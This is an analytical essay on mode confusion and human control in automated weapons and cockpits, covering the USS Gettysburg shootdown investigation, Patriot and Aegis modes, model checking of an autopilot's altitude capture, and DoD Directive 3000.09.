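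*Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, published by Task & Purpose, quotes the investigators' conclusion that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. Eyer reported that at least one person aboard the carrier said over the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough for anyone to act. The War Zone reports that crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

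The investigators also held that the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research organisation RAND, told Task & Purpose that superior officers must override an order that could be wrong or dangerous. But the second missile followed the first by about a minute, and in that time the admiral or his staff would have had to recognise the first shot as a mistake and get an order to the cruiser. Their failure to order a cease-fire for five minutes is easier to criticise, because by then the staff had seen friendly tracks and heard a plea to stop. During those minutes the third aircraft depended on someone aboard the cruiser shouting "abort".

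### The captain's decision

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and wrong given the "totality of information available" to him. It also found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it.

"Available" is a broad term in this finding, because information can be available in a strike group without appearing on the captain's display or reaching him by voice. An operator may know that a jet is friendly, another ship may have its correct track, and a technician may know that IFF is failing. A captain can combine these facts only if people pass them on. The investigators acknowledged part of this difficulty when they wrote that earlier actions and decisions, some beyond the captain's control, had constrained him.

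They still held that he could have understood and reduced the risks from both the faulty equipment and the crew's lack of proficiency. This is a stronger criticism than saying he misread a screen. A captain is responsible for finding out which systems are broken, and one who knows IFF is unreliable can require a second check before firing. How far Hodges fell short depends on what his crew had told him about the failures, which the redactions leave unclear.

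"Low situational awareness" explains little by itself, for the reasons Dekker and Hollnagel gave. The more useful evidence is that the crew thought IFF was working, thought all the friendly aircraft had landed, and saw two tracks marked "unknown". Each of these was false or misleading, and investigators could check each against the condition of the equipment, the flight schedule and the positions of the jets.

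Responsibility also extended above the ship. When he signed off on the investigation, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude" and better support.

Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times reports that he was removed, but Eyer wrote that the Navy had not fired him. The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) presents his departure as a routine handover to Captain John Lucas. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*, a senior official said the Navy had taken action against "all the operators involved", which could range from withdrawing a watch qualification to proceedings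 under military law. He declined to publish the results.

### Software faults across the fleet

At a December 2025 briefing on the investigation, Navy officials said that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". More than 30 Navy surface warships had taken part in the sustained fighting in the region, and the Navy had found Aegis software faults that posed risks to their crews. Other crews may therefore have relied on the same faulty identification equipment without shooting at a friendly aircraft.

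This makes it less likely that Gettysburg's crew were unusually careless, though they still played a part in the shootdown. If the fault was widespread and shootdowns were rare, a shootdown also required other conditions, such as a change of watch, a gap in radar coverage and a crew who thought no friendly aircraft were in the air. Eyer claimed that the Navy delivered the software to the cruiser with known faults and did not tell the crew about them. If true, the crew had even less chance of recognising the problem, but the officials did not address this claim in their published remarks.

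The Navy said it had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown to correct the IFF fault and other Aegis deficiencies. It also started 15 training initiatives. The repairs were still under way at the time of the briefing, when an official said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog of faults.

In April 2026, Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who oversees the Navy's shipboard combat systems, said that his office could now send software improvements to deployed ships much faster. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, reports that Dickinson's main example was defence against drones, so the remarks do not establish that every ship has the IFF correction. The correction by itself would also not alert a crew when IFF fails for another reason, such as a damaged antenna or a new software fault.

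## Design remedies and how they have been tested

The Navy's software correction after the Gettysburg shootdown removes one known fault. Sarter and Woods had discussed several remedies for a much wider class of problem, and what would make each one difficult or costly. They admitted that researchers had "barely begun" to produce the evidence designers would need to choose among them.

### The remedies and their costs

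The most direct remedy is to give the machine fewer and simpler modes. Designers find this hard because customers want different things and the best way to save fuel or fly precisely varies with circumstances. Weapon designers face similar pressure. Without an automatic mode, a Patriot battery could not have fired at the Hornet when the launchers became ready, but it might have been too slow against real ballistic missiles.

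A second remedy is training. Sarter and Woods wanted operators to practise using their knowledge in realistic situations and directing their attention. Teaching more facts about the automation would not be enough, since some pilots in the simulator study could recite facts they had failed to use. Well-engineered automation copes with routine situations, so each operator seldom meets the difficult ones and forgets how to handle them unless the organisation keeps paying for practice.

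The Patriot soldiers interviewed in 2019 described the same difficulty. Some dismissed poor mode awareness as a problem that training already covered, while others warned that it could lead to friendly fire or damage the system. Drzymala and colleagues noted that a crew may change modes to adjust a setting and then fail to change back. Deployed crews typically work 12 to 24 hours at a time but rarely practise monitoring for that long at home. The researchers proposed seven changes to training, including teaching soldiers why the system does something as well as which procedure to follow, and measuring their supervisory skills separately from whether they hit the target. The proposals are reasonable, but the study did not test them.

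Better displays could relieve operators of some of this burden. Sarter and Woods suggested a "history" display that would show what the operator had told the automation to do, what it had done and what it would do next in its current modes. The prediction is the hard part, because the automation's future behaviour depends on events that have not happened yet. For example, a display could correctly predict that an aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet, but the pilot could then press a button that cancels the manoeuvre.

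Designers could also signal a mode change by sound or touch, since operators' eyes are often busy. To do this well, designers would need to know how people shift attention to a new signal while doing something else. Sounds lose their value if the equipment produces too many. The steering system of USS John S. McCain had raised so many alerts before the ship's collision that the crew might not have learned much from one more tone.

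Forcing functions stop the user from continuing until a problem has been corrected. The machine may reject an impossible command, ignore it, or prompt the user for the intended action. Sarter and Woods pointed out that this works only if each intention has one correct action or the machine can infer the intention. Otherwise it has to query almost every action and will interrupt at the wrong times. A forcing function would suit the Predator crash at Nogales, because no pilot would want to stop the engine by switching consoles in flight. The Hornet's loss is a harder case, because the machine could not determine whether the director meant his order as a decision to fire.

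The last remedy is management by consent, in which every member of the team, human or machine, must agree to an input before it takes effect. Everyone would then know what had changed and could better predict what would happen next. Sarter and Woods doubted that it made sense to introduce automation to save work and then require the whole team to check every input. The McCain's computer-assisted steering mode had a limited version of this remedy, which the captain gave up when he chose backup manual mode.

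### A cruise control with two identical settings

Designers can look for mode problems before anyone operates the machine. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* (Degani, Kirlik and Shafto, 1995) attributes these problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how it behaves, or failing to predict the result of the next change. A complex machine has several components, each with its own modes, so the paper describes the machine's status as a list of all the modes active at a given moment.

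The number of possible lists grows quickly with the number of settings. A Patriot battalion's six batteries have twelve settings in total. At two values per setting, that makes 2¹², or 4,096, combinations.

A system as small as a car's cruise control can also confuse its user. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes an incident from Asaf Degani's own driving. He was in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about 10 miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and nothing in the car indicated that it was engaged. He released the accelerator, expecting to coast down the ramp. The cruise control took over with a jolt just below 40, and he lost control of the car as it entered an empty intersection.

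Andre and Degani divided the system into five levels, each combining a state of the machine with what the driver was doing:

| Level | State of the cruise control | Who controls the speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | The driver |
| 2 | On, with no speed set | The driver |
| 3 | On, with a speed stored after braking | The driver |
| 4 | Engaged, but overridden by the accelerator | The driver, until the car slows to the set speed |
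| 5 | Engaged and active | The machine |

Degani was at level 4 but behaved as if he were at a level where the car would keep slowing. The switches look the same at levels 2 and 4, and in both the driver's foot is on the accelerator. Releasing the pedal lets the car slow down at either level, but at level 4 it slows only until it reaches the set speed.

A driver who had forgotten the earlier setting could not have predicted which would happen, even with a perfect understanding of cruise control, so training is a limited remedy. To predict a machine's behaviour, a person needs to know its rules, notice the events that trigger a change, and know its present state. Andre and Degani argued that a display should show the present state so that the user doesn't have to remember it. A light that came on whenever the cruise control was engaged would have distinguished level 4 from level 2.

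### Searching for disagreements

Diagrams can reveal an ambiguity in a system with five levels, but checking larger systems requires a computer. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, described both the machine and the user's understanding of it as state machines, which are lists of possible states with rules for moving between them. In model checking, a program feeds the same events to both descriptions, in every possible order, and looks for a state in which they disagree.

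Rushby tested the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions in DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft. One crew had permission to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain entered the new altitude, which armed the altitude capture function. The aircraft should have levelled off at 5,000 feet whichever climb mode he used.

As the aircraft neared 5,000 feet, the autopilot began levelling off. It switched to a new pitch mode and disarmed the capture function, since the manoeuvre was already under way. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which took the autopilot out of the levelling mode and left nothing to stop the climb. The only warning was that "ALT" disappeared from a small window. The captain noticed as they passed 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500.

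Rushby's description of the autopilot needed only its pitch mode, which had four possible values, and whether capture was armed. For the pilot, he assumed a simple belief: once armed, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. The two descriptions agree if this condition holds:

*The pilot expects the aircraft to level off* if and only if *capture is armed* or *the autopilot is in the levelling mode*.

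The program found a sequence that broke the condition:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| The pilot arms capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

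This is the sequence that had caught the captain, and the search took 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time.

The method was more useful when Rushby tested a repair. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had studied the same incident by hand and proposed keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found a new disagreement, because selecting altitude hold now disarmed capture without the pilot expecting it. He corrected that and found another. If the pilot pressed the capture button again to cancel after the aircraft had begun levelling off, capture would disarm but the aircraft would level off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the button during the manoeuvre, and the program found no more errors.

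That success depends partly on how he wrote the last repair. It disabled the button in both the autopilot and the pilot's model, so the analysis assumes the pilot knows the button will not work. A pilot who didn't know this could press it, believe capture was off, and be surprised when the aircraft levelled off. Each repair may add a rule that pilots have to learn, and the search cannot establish whether they will learn it.

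Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about capture could become wrong at any time. The program found many errors. He then added a light that was on whenever capture was armed, and had the pilot check it before every action. With the light, the pilot's belief was correct after every action the pilot took. The result supports Andre and Degani's case for displaying the present state, but it depends on the pilot always looking. On USS Vincennes, for example, the captain's adviser had the airliner's altitude on the screen in front of him but relied on his colleagues' reports.

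### What the search leaves out

Rushby acknowledged that he did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot. He wanted to find problems, not to prove that none existed. The analysis covered only a small part of human thinking and could not show whether an operator would recall the right model or have enough attention left to use it.

*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, reviews this approach and related ones. The main technical limit of this approach is that the number of states grows as analysts add components, and can exceed a computer's memory. Rushby's example had between 7 and 14 states, though he noted that engineers routinely check other systems with tens of millions. Continuous quantities such as speed are harder to handle, and the methods available at the time of the review could include no more than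 about six at once.

A more serious limit is that the models may be inaccurate, showing problems that the real system does not have and missing ones that it does. Descriptions of what users believe are particularly doubtful, since people's mental models are incomplete and unstable. Supporters of the method reply that it does not need to capture any one person's beliefs, because if a plausible reading of the training manual leads to a surprise, other people are likely to make the same mistake.

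Some checks test only the display, so they can reveal a bad design without anyone having to guess what the operator believes. Bolton and colleagues describe an analysis of a pump that delivers medicine into a patient's vein. The researchers used a program to check whether one of three messages always appeared on the top line of the pump's screen while it was delivering medicine. The program found that pressing a certain key replaced the message while the medicine kept flowing. A similar check on the Predator's ground station could have tested whether switching consoles in flight could ever stop the engine without a warning.

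The number of accidents such analysis would have prevented is harder to estimate. Many of the published aviation examples reproduce problems researchers already knew about, including the MD-88's altitude capture and the speed protection on an early Airbus A320. A search would also have found the hazard in the Patriot order to ready the launchers, but only if an analyst had thought to model a director who regarded the order as only preparation. Units improvised the standby practice during the war, so the analyst would have had to update the model within days.

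Such models also omit fatigue unless analysts represent its effects, as Rushby did with forgetfulness. They can leave out faults too. A model in which every IFF reply reaches the screen would not have predicted what happened aboard USS Gettysburg. Researchers have tried to fill some of these gaps. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined model checking with a simulation of the pilot and the aircraft over time. Bolton, Zheng and Kang, in *A formal method for including the probability of erroneous human task behavior*, added estimates of how likely people are to make mistakes. These estimates could help designers decide which errors to fix first, although the ranking would depend on their accuracy.

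### Decision support for naval officers

The loss of Iran Air Flight 655 led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). The programme tested displays with people in a laboratory with six workstations that imitated those in an Aegis cruiser's combat information center.

The researchers first studied officers using the existing displays. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, reported that these displays served experienced decision makers poorly in crowded coastal scenarios, where a ship on a peacekeeping mission has to pick out threats among ordinary traffic. They built a prototype with six modules, meant to help officers decide either by recognising a familiar pattern or by building an explanation that fits the evidence. The prototype combined data that operators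 of the existing systems had to assemble themselves. One module drew a track's recent movements as a profile, on which Flight 655 would have appeared as a rising line.

Eight experienced Navy teams then worked through scenarios, using either their existing displays alone or those displays and the prototype together. With the prototype, they needed fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

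This is some of the most relevant evidence on military displays because the participants were trained officers doing a realistic version of their job. But only eight teams took part, and the prototype changed many things at once, so it is unclear which module helped. The third result is also ambiguous. More defensive action is an improvement if the threats are real, but the Vincennes crew mistakenly acted against an aircraft that was no threat. To test whether the display prevents such mistakes, a study would also have to count actions against harmless aircraft.

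The Navy researchers later planned a larger comparison with officers from the Navy's surface warfare school. Eight six-person teams would use the ordinary simulator, and another eight would use the prototype and get extra training. If the second group did better, the reason could be the display, the training or both. The researchers also ran five teams with the prototype alone to refine the method, but a group that small could separate the effects of the display and the training only if those effects were large.

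Combat stress is also hard to reproduce in a laboratory. In another experiment on tactical decision-making, training clearly affected how well teams performed, but the researchers found no conclusive evidence that the level of stress did. Stress may still matter in combat. Because a simulated attack puts no one's life at risk, it may be too mild to test whether a display will work during a real attack.

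### Telling users how reliable an aid is

The TADMUS prototype presented information about the track more clearly. Gettysburg's crew also needed to know how far to trust the information. Researchers have studied this kind of trust with combat-identification aids, which let a soldier query a distant person much as a ship queries an aircraft. A valid reply means "friend". Without one, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose equipment is not working.

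In 2009, Lu Wang, Greg Jamieson and Justin Hollands tested a target identification aid with 24 participants in a simulated shooting task. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was. They measured reliance by how much the aid changed a participant's readiness to identify a target as hostile. Participants who were told the reliability relied on the aid more appropriately than those who had to judge it from experience.

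Users can learn from a briefing how reliable an aid usually is, but not whether it is working now. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson put the aid's reliability on the display. Participants used the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the identification than when it showed the two separately. A ship's console might similarly mark a track "no reply, IFF degraded" instead of "unknown".

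These experiments used university participants, not soldiers, and the researchers set the aid's reliability, so the computer had the true figure. On a warship, the system would have to estimate its own reliability, and with intermittent faults the right level of trust keeps changing. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, by Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues including Neyedli, participants identified the dominant colour in an image with help from an aid whose reliability rose or fell. Changing reliability is closer to the behaviour of a failing IFF receiver than a fixed percentage is, although picking a colour is very different from deciding whether to fire.

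Other researchers who told people how likely an aid was to be right have had mixed results. Some found that this information improved users' trust and performance, while others found that people still did not rely on the aid. In one experiment, 22 trained operators of unmanned aircraft used a hypothetical target-identification system of either high or low reliability. The difference in reliability changed their trust less than the researchers had intended, and fatigue appeared to alter how trust affected their use of the system. Fatigue would matter on watches as long as those some of Gettysburg's sailors had worked.

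According to *Trusted Partners*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defence research has focused less on trust in human-machine teams than on technical features meant to make systems trustworthy, such as explanations. But a feature that makes a system easier to audit may not help an operator who has a minute to decide.

### Approval and veto

Reliability information helps only if the operator has a chance to act on it. Two common arrangements that provide this chance are management by consent, in which the machine waits for approval, and management by exception, in which it goes ahead unless the operator objects. These correspond roughly to semi-automatic and automatic engagement.

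Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter tested consent in 2001 with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each flew eight simulated descents in which the automation proposed to carry out instructions from air traffic control. In every descent, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automation was going to carry it out in the wrong way. The pilots often missed these conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially when short of time. They were worst at spotting problems in how the automation would carry out an instruction, particularly when it did more than they expected.

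The experiment is strong evidence that people can approve an action without understanding it, because the participants were professional pilots doing a familiar task. It did not involve weapons, but an officer could similarly check a target and approve a shot without noticing that the system will also engage a second target. A request for consent should therefore list everything the system is about to do, including anything the operator did not ask for. Operators would need time to read this list, and the pilots who missed the conflicts did not have enough time.

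Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell studied a similar choice in a simulation where one person supervised several unmanned aircraft on strike missions with varying levels of automation. At the highest level, the system armed and fired weapons when the conditions were met unless the operator vetoed it. At a lower level, it showed future schedule conflicts and suggested changes for the operator to approve. Under heavy workload, some operators with these suggestions became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that their performance suffered. The simulation tested time management, not the ability to recognise friendly aircraft, so it is no evidence that a veto is safer. It does show that asking for approval can take attention away from the rest of the job.

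### A separate setting for each track

Tjerk de Greef, Henryk Arciszewski and colleagues in the Netherlands designed a naval console that could use a different automation setting for each target it tracked. It might identify an ordinary airliner itself but leave a suspicious aircraft to the operator. It could also take over more targets when the operator became busy, an approach called adaptive automation. In a small evaluation with naval personnel, the researchers reported that the adaptive version helped when workload was high.

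This avoids the all-or-nothing choice that Hawley criticised in Patriot. A crew could let the system fire by itself at ballistic missiles but require approval for anything that might be an aircraft. But a false classification would still put an aircraft under the wrong rule, as a false missile track apparently did near Karbala.

The console also creates more modes. Instead of remembering one setting for the whole system, an operator with 40 tracks may have to remember 40. If the system changes some of these settings while the operator is busy, it makes indirect mode changes when he or she is least likely to notice them. Asking for consent to each change would prevent surprises but add work when the operator is already busy. A sensible compromise might be to let the system take over the labelling of tracks without asking, but never the authority to fire.

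Measures of workload and overall performance cannot show whether operators keep up with changes in the automation's settings. Researchers could test this with the kind of probes that Sarter and Woods used with airline pilots, for example by changing the setting for one tracked aircraft during a busy scenario and asking the operator what the system will do if that aircraft turns towards the ship.

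## What the labels manual, semi-automatic and automatic leave out

The name of a setting mainly identifies who has to act before the weapon fires, whether the setting applies to a single track or a whole battery. Public debate about weapons often uses a similar three-part scheme, in which a person "in the loop" must approve each engagement, a person "on the loop" can veto one, and a person "out of the loop" can do neither. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

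The US Department of Defense's autonomous weapons policy did not use the phrase "human in the loop", as CSIS, a Washington research organisation, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* before the department revised the policy in 2023.

### What the loop scheme covers

| Position | What the person may do | What happens if the person does nothing |
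|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approve or refuse the engagement | The weapon holds fire |
| On the loop | Stop the engagement | The weapon fires |
| Out of the loop | Nothing, once the system is active | The weapon fires |

The scheme is clearest about what happens when nobody acts. This matters because operators leave their consoles, as the Phalanx operator aboard USS Stark did, or can't decide.

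The labels are much less informative about what people do than about whether they have to act. Both a gunner who finds a target by eye and fires by hand and a Phalanx operator in the mode the Navy calls manual are in the loop, although the Phalanx operator receives a finished recommendation and has a few seconds to accept it. Captain Rogers of USS Vincennes had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute.

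Lack of time can also change a person's position without any change of setting. Suppose an operator in automatic mode needs 20 seconds to judge a track, and the system will fire in 10. The operator has a veto but not enough time to make an informed decision about using it. In semi-automatic mode, the same operator would have to either approve the shot without having judged the track or refuse a shot that might save the unit.

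The scheme also treats an engagement as one decision, although a person may control the firing but have little part in identifying the target. Even if a soldier had to authorise the shot at the Tornado, the computer had already completed the most important step by classifying the aircraft as a missile.

### Aegis and Patriot

Patriot and Aegis can both fire without a human command, but the US Army and Navy have given their crews different instructions about when to rely on the automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), written for the research centre CSET, argues that the Army's practice favoured the system's decisions while the Navy's favoured human ones.

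Aegis crews control much of the automation through rules called doctrines. In ordinary military usage, doctrine is guidance for people. An Aegis doctrine is an instruction to the computer, which crews set up in advance and which then applies to every track that meets its conditions. Kahn and colleagues match these rules with Patriot's settings roughly as follows:

| Division of work | Aegis | Patriot |
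|---|---|---|
| A person identifies each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | Identification doctrine | Automatic identification mode |
| The computer sends IFF queries within a chosen area | IFF doctrine | No separate setting listed |
| The computer removes tracks that it classes as false, such as weather clutter | Drop-Track doctrine | No separate setting listed |
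| The computer picks out threats and a person fires | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The "SM" in Auto SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's main air-defence weapon. Despite the mode's name, a person fires the missile. Phalanx's manual mode divides the work between person and machine in the same way, so a sailor on a ship with both weapons may find the same arrangement called "auto" on the missile system and "manual" on the gun.

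Crews can activate the three doctrines for IFF, identification and dropping tracks separately or together, which gives eight combinations, not counting the choice of how the ship will fire. Each doctrine also has its own conditions. To predict what the ship will do with a particular aircraft, a sailor has to know which doctrines are active and whether the aircraft meets their conditions, neither of which can be learned from the label "automatic".

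Drop-Track affects control without firing anything. If its criteria are wrong for the local conditions, the computer could remove a real aircraft from the display. The crew would still have full authority over every shot but would be deciding from an incomplete picture, and no label for the engagement mode would show this.

### Whether the two services really differ

Kahn and colleagues' evidence about the Army is fairly strong. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and the Army's own inquiry criticised its training for relying on rote drills. For the Navy, they cite the practice of having several qualified sailors help identify a track even when Aegis could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual that warns that IFF equipment may be faulty.

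The manual is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it came out three years too late to influence the crew of USS Vincennes. It also contains the advice that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed the manual would doubt the equipment in principle but still treat a friendly aircraft as hostile when the equipment failed.

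The Vincennes case only partly supports the contrast. The captain's adviser relied on his colleagues' reports and ignored the correct altitude on his own screen, which fits a preference for people over machines. But the identification supervisor seems to have trusted an IFF reading too much. Kahn and colleagues give Aegis too much credit when they write that it identified the airliner as a climbing civilian aircraft. The system's computers recorded the climb but could not tell what type of aircraft it was.

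USS Gettysburg shot down the Navy jet a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. Investigators faulted the cruiser's crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, the same fault Kahn and colleagues attribute to the Army. One ship does not represent the whole Navy, but the incident makes it harder to argue that a human-centred tradition reliably makes crews sceptical of their technology.

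The two weapons also had different jobs. The Army said it preferred automatic mode because ballistic missiles leave very little time for a decision. The Navy also uses automatic mode when it is equally short of time, as USS Jarrett's crew did with their Phalanx in 1991. This suggests that the speed of the threat explains at least some of what Kahn and colleagues attribute to organisational culture. Comparing the number of accidents cannot show whether speed or culture matters more, because the two systems have faced different numbers of friendly aircraft in different wars.

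They also write that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents Patriot was only in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement, but they do not specify which incidents. Patriot fired in just two of the incidents they count, the losses of the Tornado and the Hornet. If they mean the Tornado, they support the view that the Patriot crew authorised the shot. If they also mean the Hornet, they contradict Hawley, who wrote that the batteries involved were in automatic mode.

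The documents therefore show that the two services wrote different instructions for similar automation, but not that the instructions made crews behave differently when the system was wrong. A direct test would give Army and Navy crews the same false tracks and the same time to decide, then count how many each group fired at.

### When approval becomes a formality

Hawley concluded from his work on Patriot that an automated system becomes fully automated in practice if its crew is inadequately trained. Kahn and colleagues quote a version of this claim in which semi-automatic systems with poorly trained crews are "de facto" fully automated.

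A little arithmetic makes the claim more precise. Suppose a system wrongly recommends firing at a friendly aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, the chance that it fires is *a*, the chance that the operator approves. In automatic mode, it is 1 − *v*, where *v* is the chance that the operator vetoes the shot in time. The two modes are equally dangerous to the aircraft when

*a* = 1 − *v*.

A crew that approves 95 of every 100 false recommendations in semi-automatic mode and vetoes 5 of every 100 in automatic mode lets 95 go ahead in both. These numbers are hypothetical, and nobody has published real ones for Patriot. In Olson and Sarter's experiment, airline pilots let flawed automated plans go ahead, which suggests that the approval rate for false recommendations can be high even among professionals.

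The claim has limits. Even with a poorly trained crew, a semi-automatic system holds fire if the operator is absent or undecided, and an automatic one does not. People can also introduce errors the machine did not make. Vincennes's computers had the airliner's correct altitude, and Gettysburg's screens reportedly showed the two jets as "unknown". In those cases the crews did much more than accept a recommendation, so calling the systems fully automated would hide the crews' part in the outcome.

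*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued 28 existing air-defence systems and examined failures involving four of them, including the losses of Iran Air Flight 655, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and the aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003. Campaigners and diplomats had been debating "meaningful human control" over weapons since the British organisation Article 36 introduced the term in 2013, but they had focused mostly on future weapons.

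Bode and Watts called human control "meaningless" in two senses. First, operators cannot deliberate, because the systems work too fast, their tasks are too complex, and the crews are under too much pressure. Second, control has come to mean less over time, as armed forces have handed one task after another to machines and left operators to supervise passively. They described the operators' remaining roles as "minimal but impossibly complex".

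They also argued that this history has created an unspoken norm about what is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use air-defence systems, and diplomats tend to regard these systems as unproblematic because they operate under strict limits. If governments accept that a supervisor with seconds to act has adequate control in air defence, they may accept the same for other weapons, whatever they agree at the United Nations.

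There is good evidence that operators could not deliberate, at least in the cases that went wrong. The claim of a decline over time is harder to support from accidents, because Bode and Watts chose cases in which control had failed. In their earliest case, from 1988, the crew performed most of the steps by hand, and more people died than in the shooting down of Flight 752 in 2020. A better argument for the decline comes from the equipment. Comparing Patriot with Hawk, Hawley describes people giving up work they used to do themselves.

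After 2003, the Army added oversight to Patriot's engagement decisions and introduced Weapon Safe. Bode and Watts acknowledged that failures like Patriot's had led to some tactical changes, but objected that nobody had reconsidered whether to keep adding automation.

They proposed three conditions for meaningful control. The operator must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation; and be able to scrutinise the machine's decision instead of simply trusting it. They also said operators should be able to abort an attack, and wanted international law to require all this.

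The Patriot crew in the Tornado case could abort a missile and may have had to authorise it, but they barely met the three conditions. The Army had not told crews that the system could mistake an aircraft for a missile, this battery had no direct link to its headquarters, and its crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley would have started with better training. Bode and Watts thought that strict training was necessary but that no amount of it could overcome every limit on what operators can do.

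### The case for keeping the labels

The conditions that Bode and Watts proposed are harder to enforce than a mode. A commander can order every battery into semi-automatic mode, crews can comply within moments, and an inspector can check the setting. A crew ordered to "understand the situation" would have nothing definite to do, and two inspectors might disagree about whether it had complied.

Labels also establish who has authority. If a person must approve each shot, everyone involved knows that the weapon should not fire without that person's consent, and investigators know whom to question if it does. This helps in a battalion with six batteries. But authority is only part of control. According to Hawley's account of the Hornet's loss, the tactical director had the authority to order the launchers ready but did not know, or had forgotten, that doing so would fire them.

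The US government uses its own categories mainly to decide how closely to examine a weapon. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development and again before fielding. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, the directive only determines which weapons need this extra review, though many people wrongly think it bans some of them.

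A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the review, so a developer cannot avoid the review by promising that crews will normally use the semi-autonomous mode. The rule is sensible because a crew can select the wrong mode or lose track of which one is active.

The directive exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a crewed ship or vehicle, or an occupied installation, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The targets must be equipment, not people. A gun like Phalanx fits this description well. Patriot fits it when it guards an airbase, but less obviously when it covers an army on the move, as the batteries near Karbala did. The exemption thus includes the weapons with the longest record of accidental engagements. They still go through the ordinary approval process, and the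 directive's rules on testing and displays apply to them.

Just Security, another law and policy website, argued in July 2026 that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and similar terms, and that careless use could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy the weapons. It recommended tighter definitions within the existing directive rather than a new scheme. Tighter definitions are a reasonable way to decide who reviews a weapon, but an operator at a console still needs another way to know what the system will do next.

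### What Directive 3000.09 requires of displays

The directive addresses the operator's needs more directly in a short passage about the interface. The interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators", for example by making clear which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching system functions on and off.

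These requirements closely match what Sarter and Woods found missing in airliners. A Patriot display with the message "this battery will fire when a launcher becomes ready" would have met the requirement to show what the system will do, and might have stopped the tactical director from giving his order. But the directive gives that kind of indication only as an example, so a designer could try to make the interface understandable another way.

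"System status" is also open to interpretation. Under a narrow reading, a display could meet the requirement by correctly showing the engagement mode, without showing whether IFF was working, which Gettysburg's watch team needed to know.

The demand for clear procedures is the easiest to satisfy on paper, but even a clear procedure depends on someone remembering it under pressure. The Predator pilot at Nogales had a checklist and missed the step that would have kept the engine running.

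The directive refers developers to MIL-STD-882E for system safety, but its passage on interfaces names no standard. The department's general standard for designing equipment around its users is MIL-STD-1472. A contract that invokes a detailed standard gives the buyer something more definite to enforce than a word like "transparent".

The directive also requires realistic testing, and further tests when changes to a weapon's design or operating environment make them necessary. The standby practice that probably contributed to the Hornet's loss changed how crews used existing controls, but not the equipment. A similar improvisation could go untested unless the services treat new ways of using equipment as changes that require testing.

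Most broadly, the directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This allows for both a ship's gun with seconds to fire and a missile battery with a minute, but it sets no minimum for the operator's time or knowledge. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a ban on such weapons, called the directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

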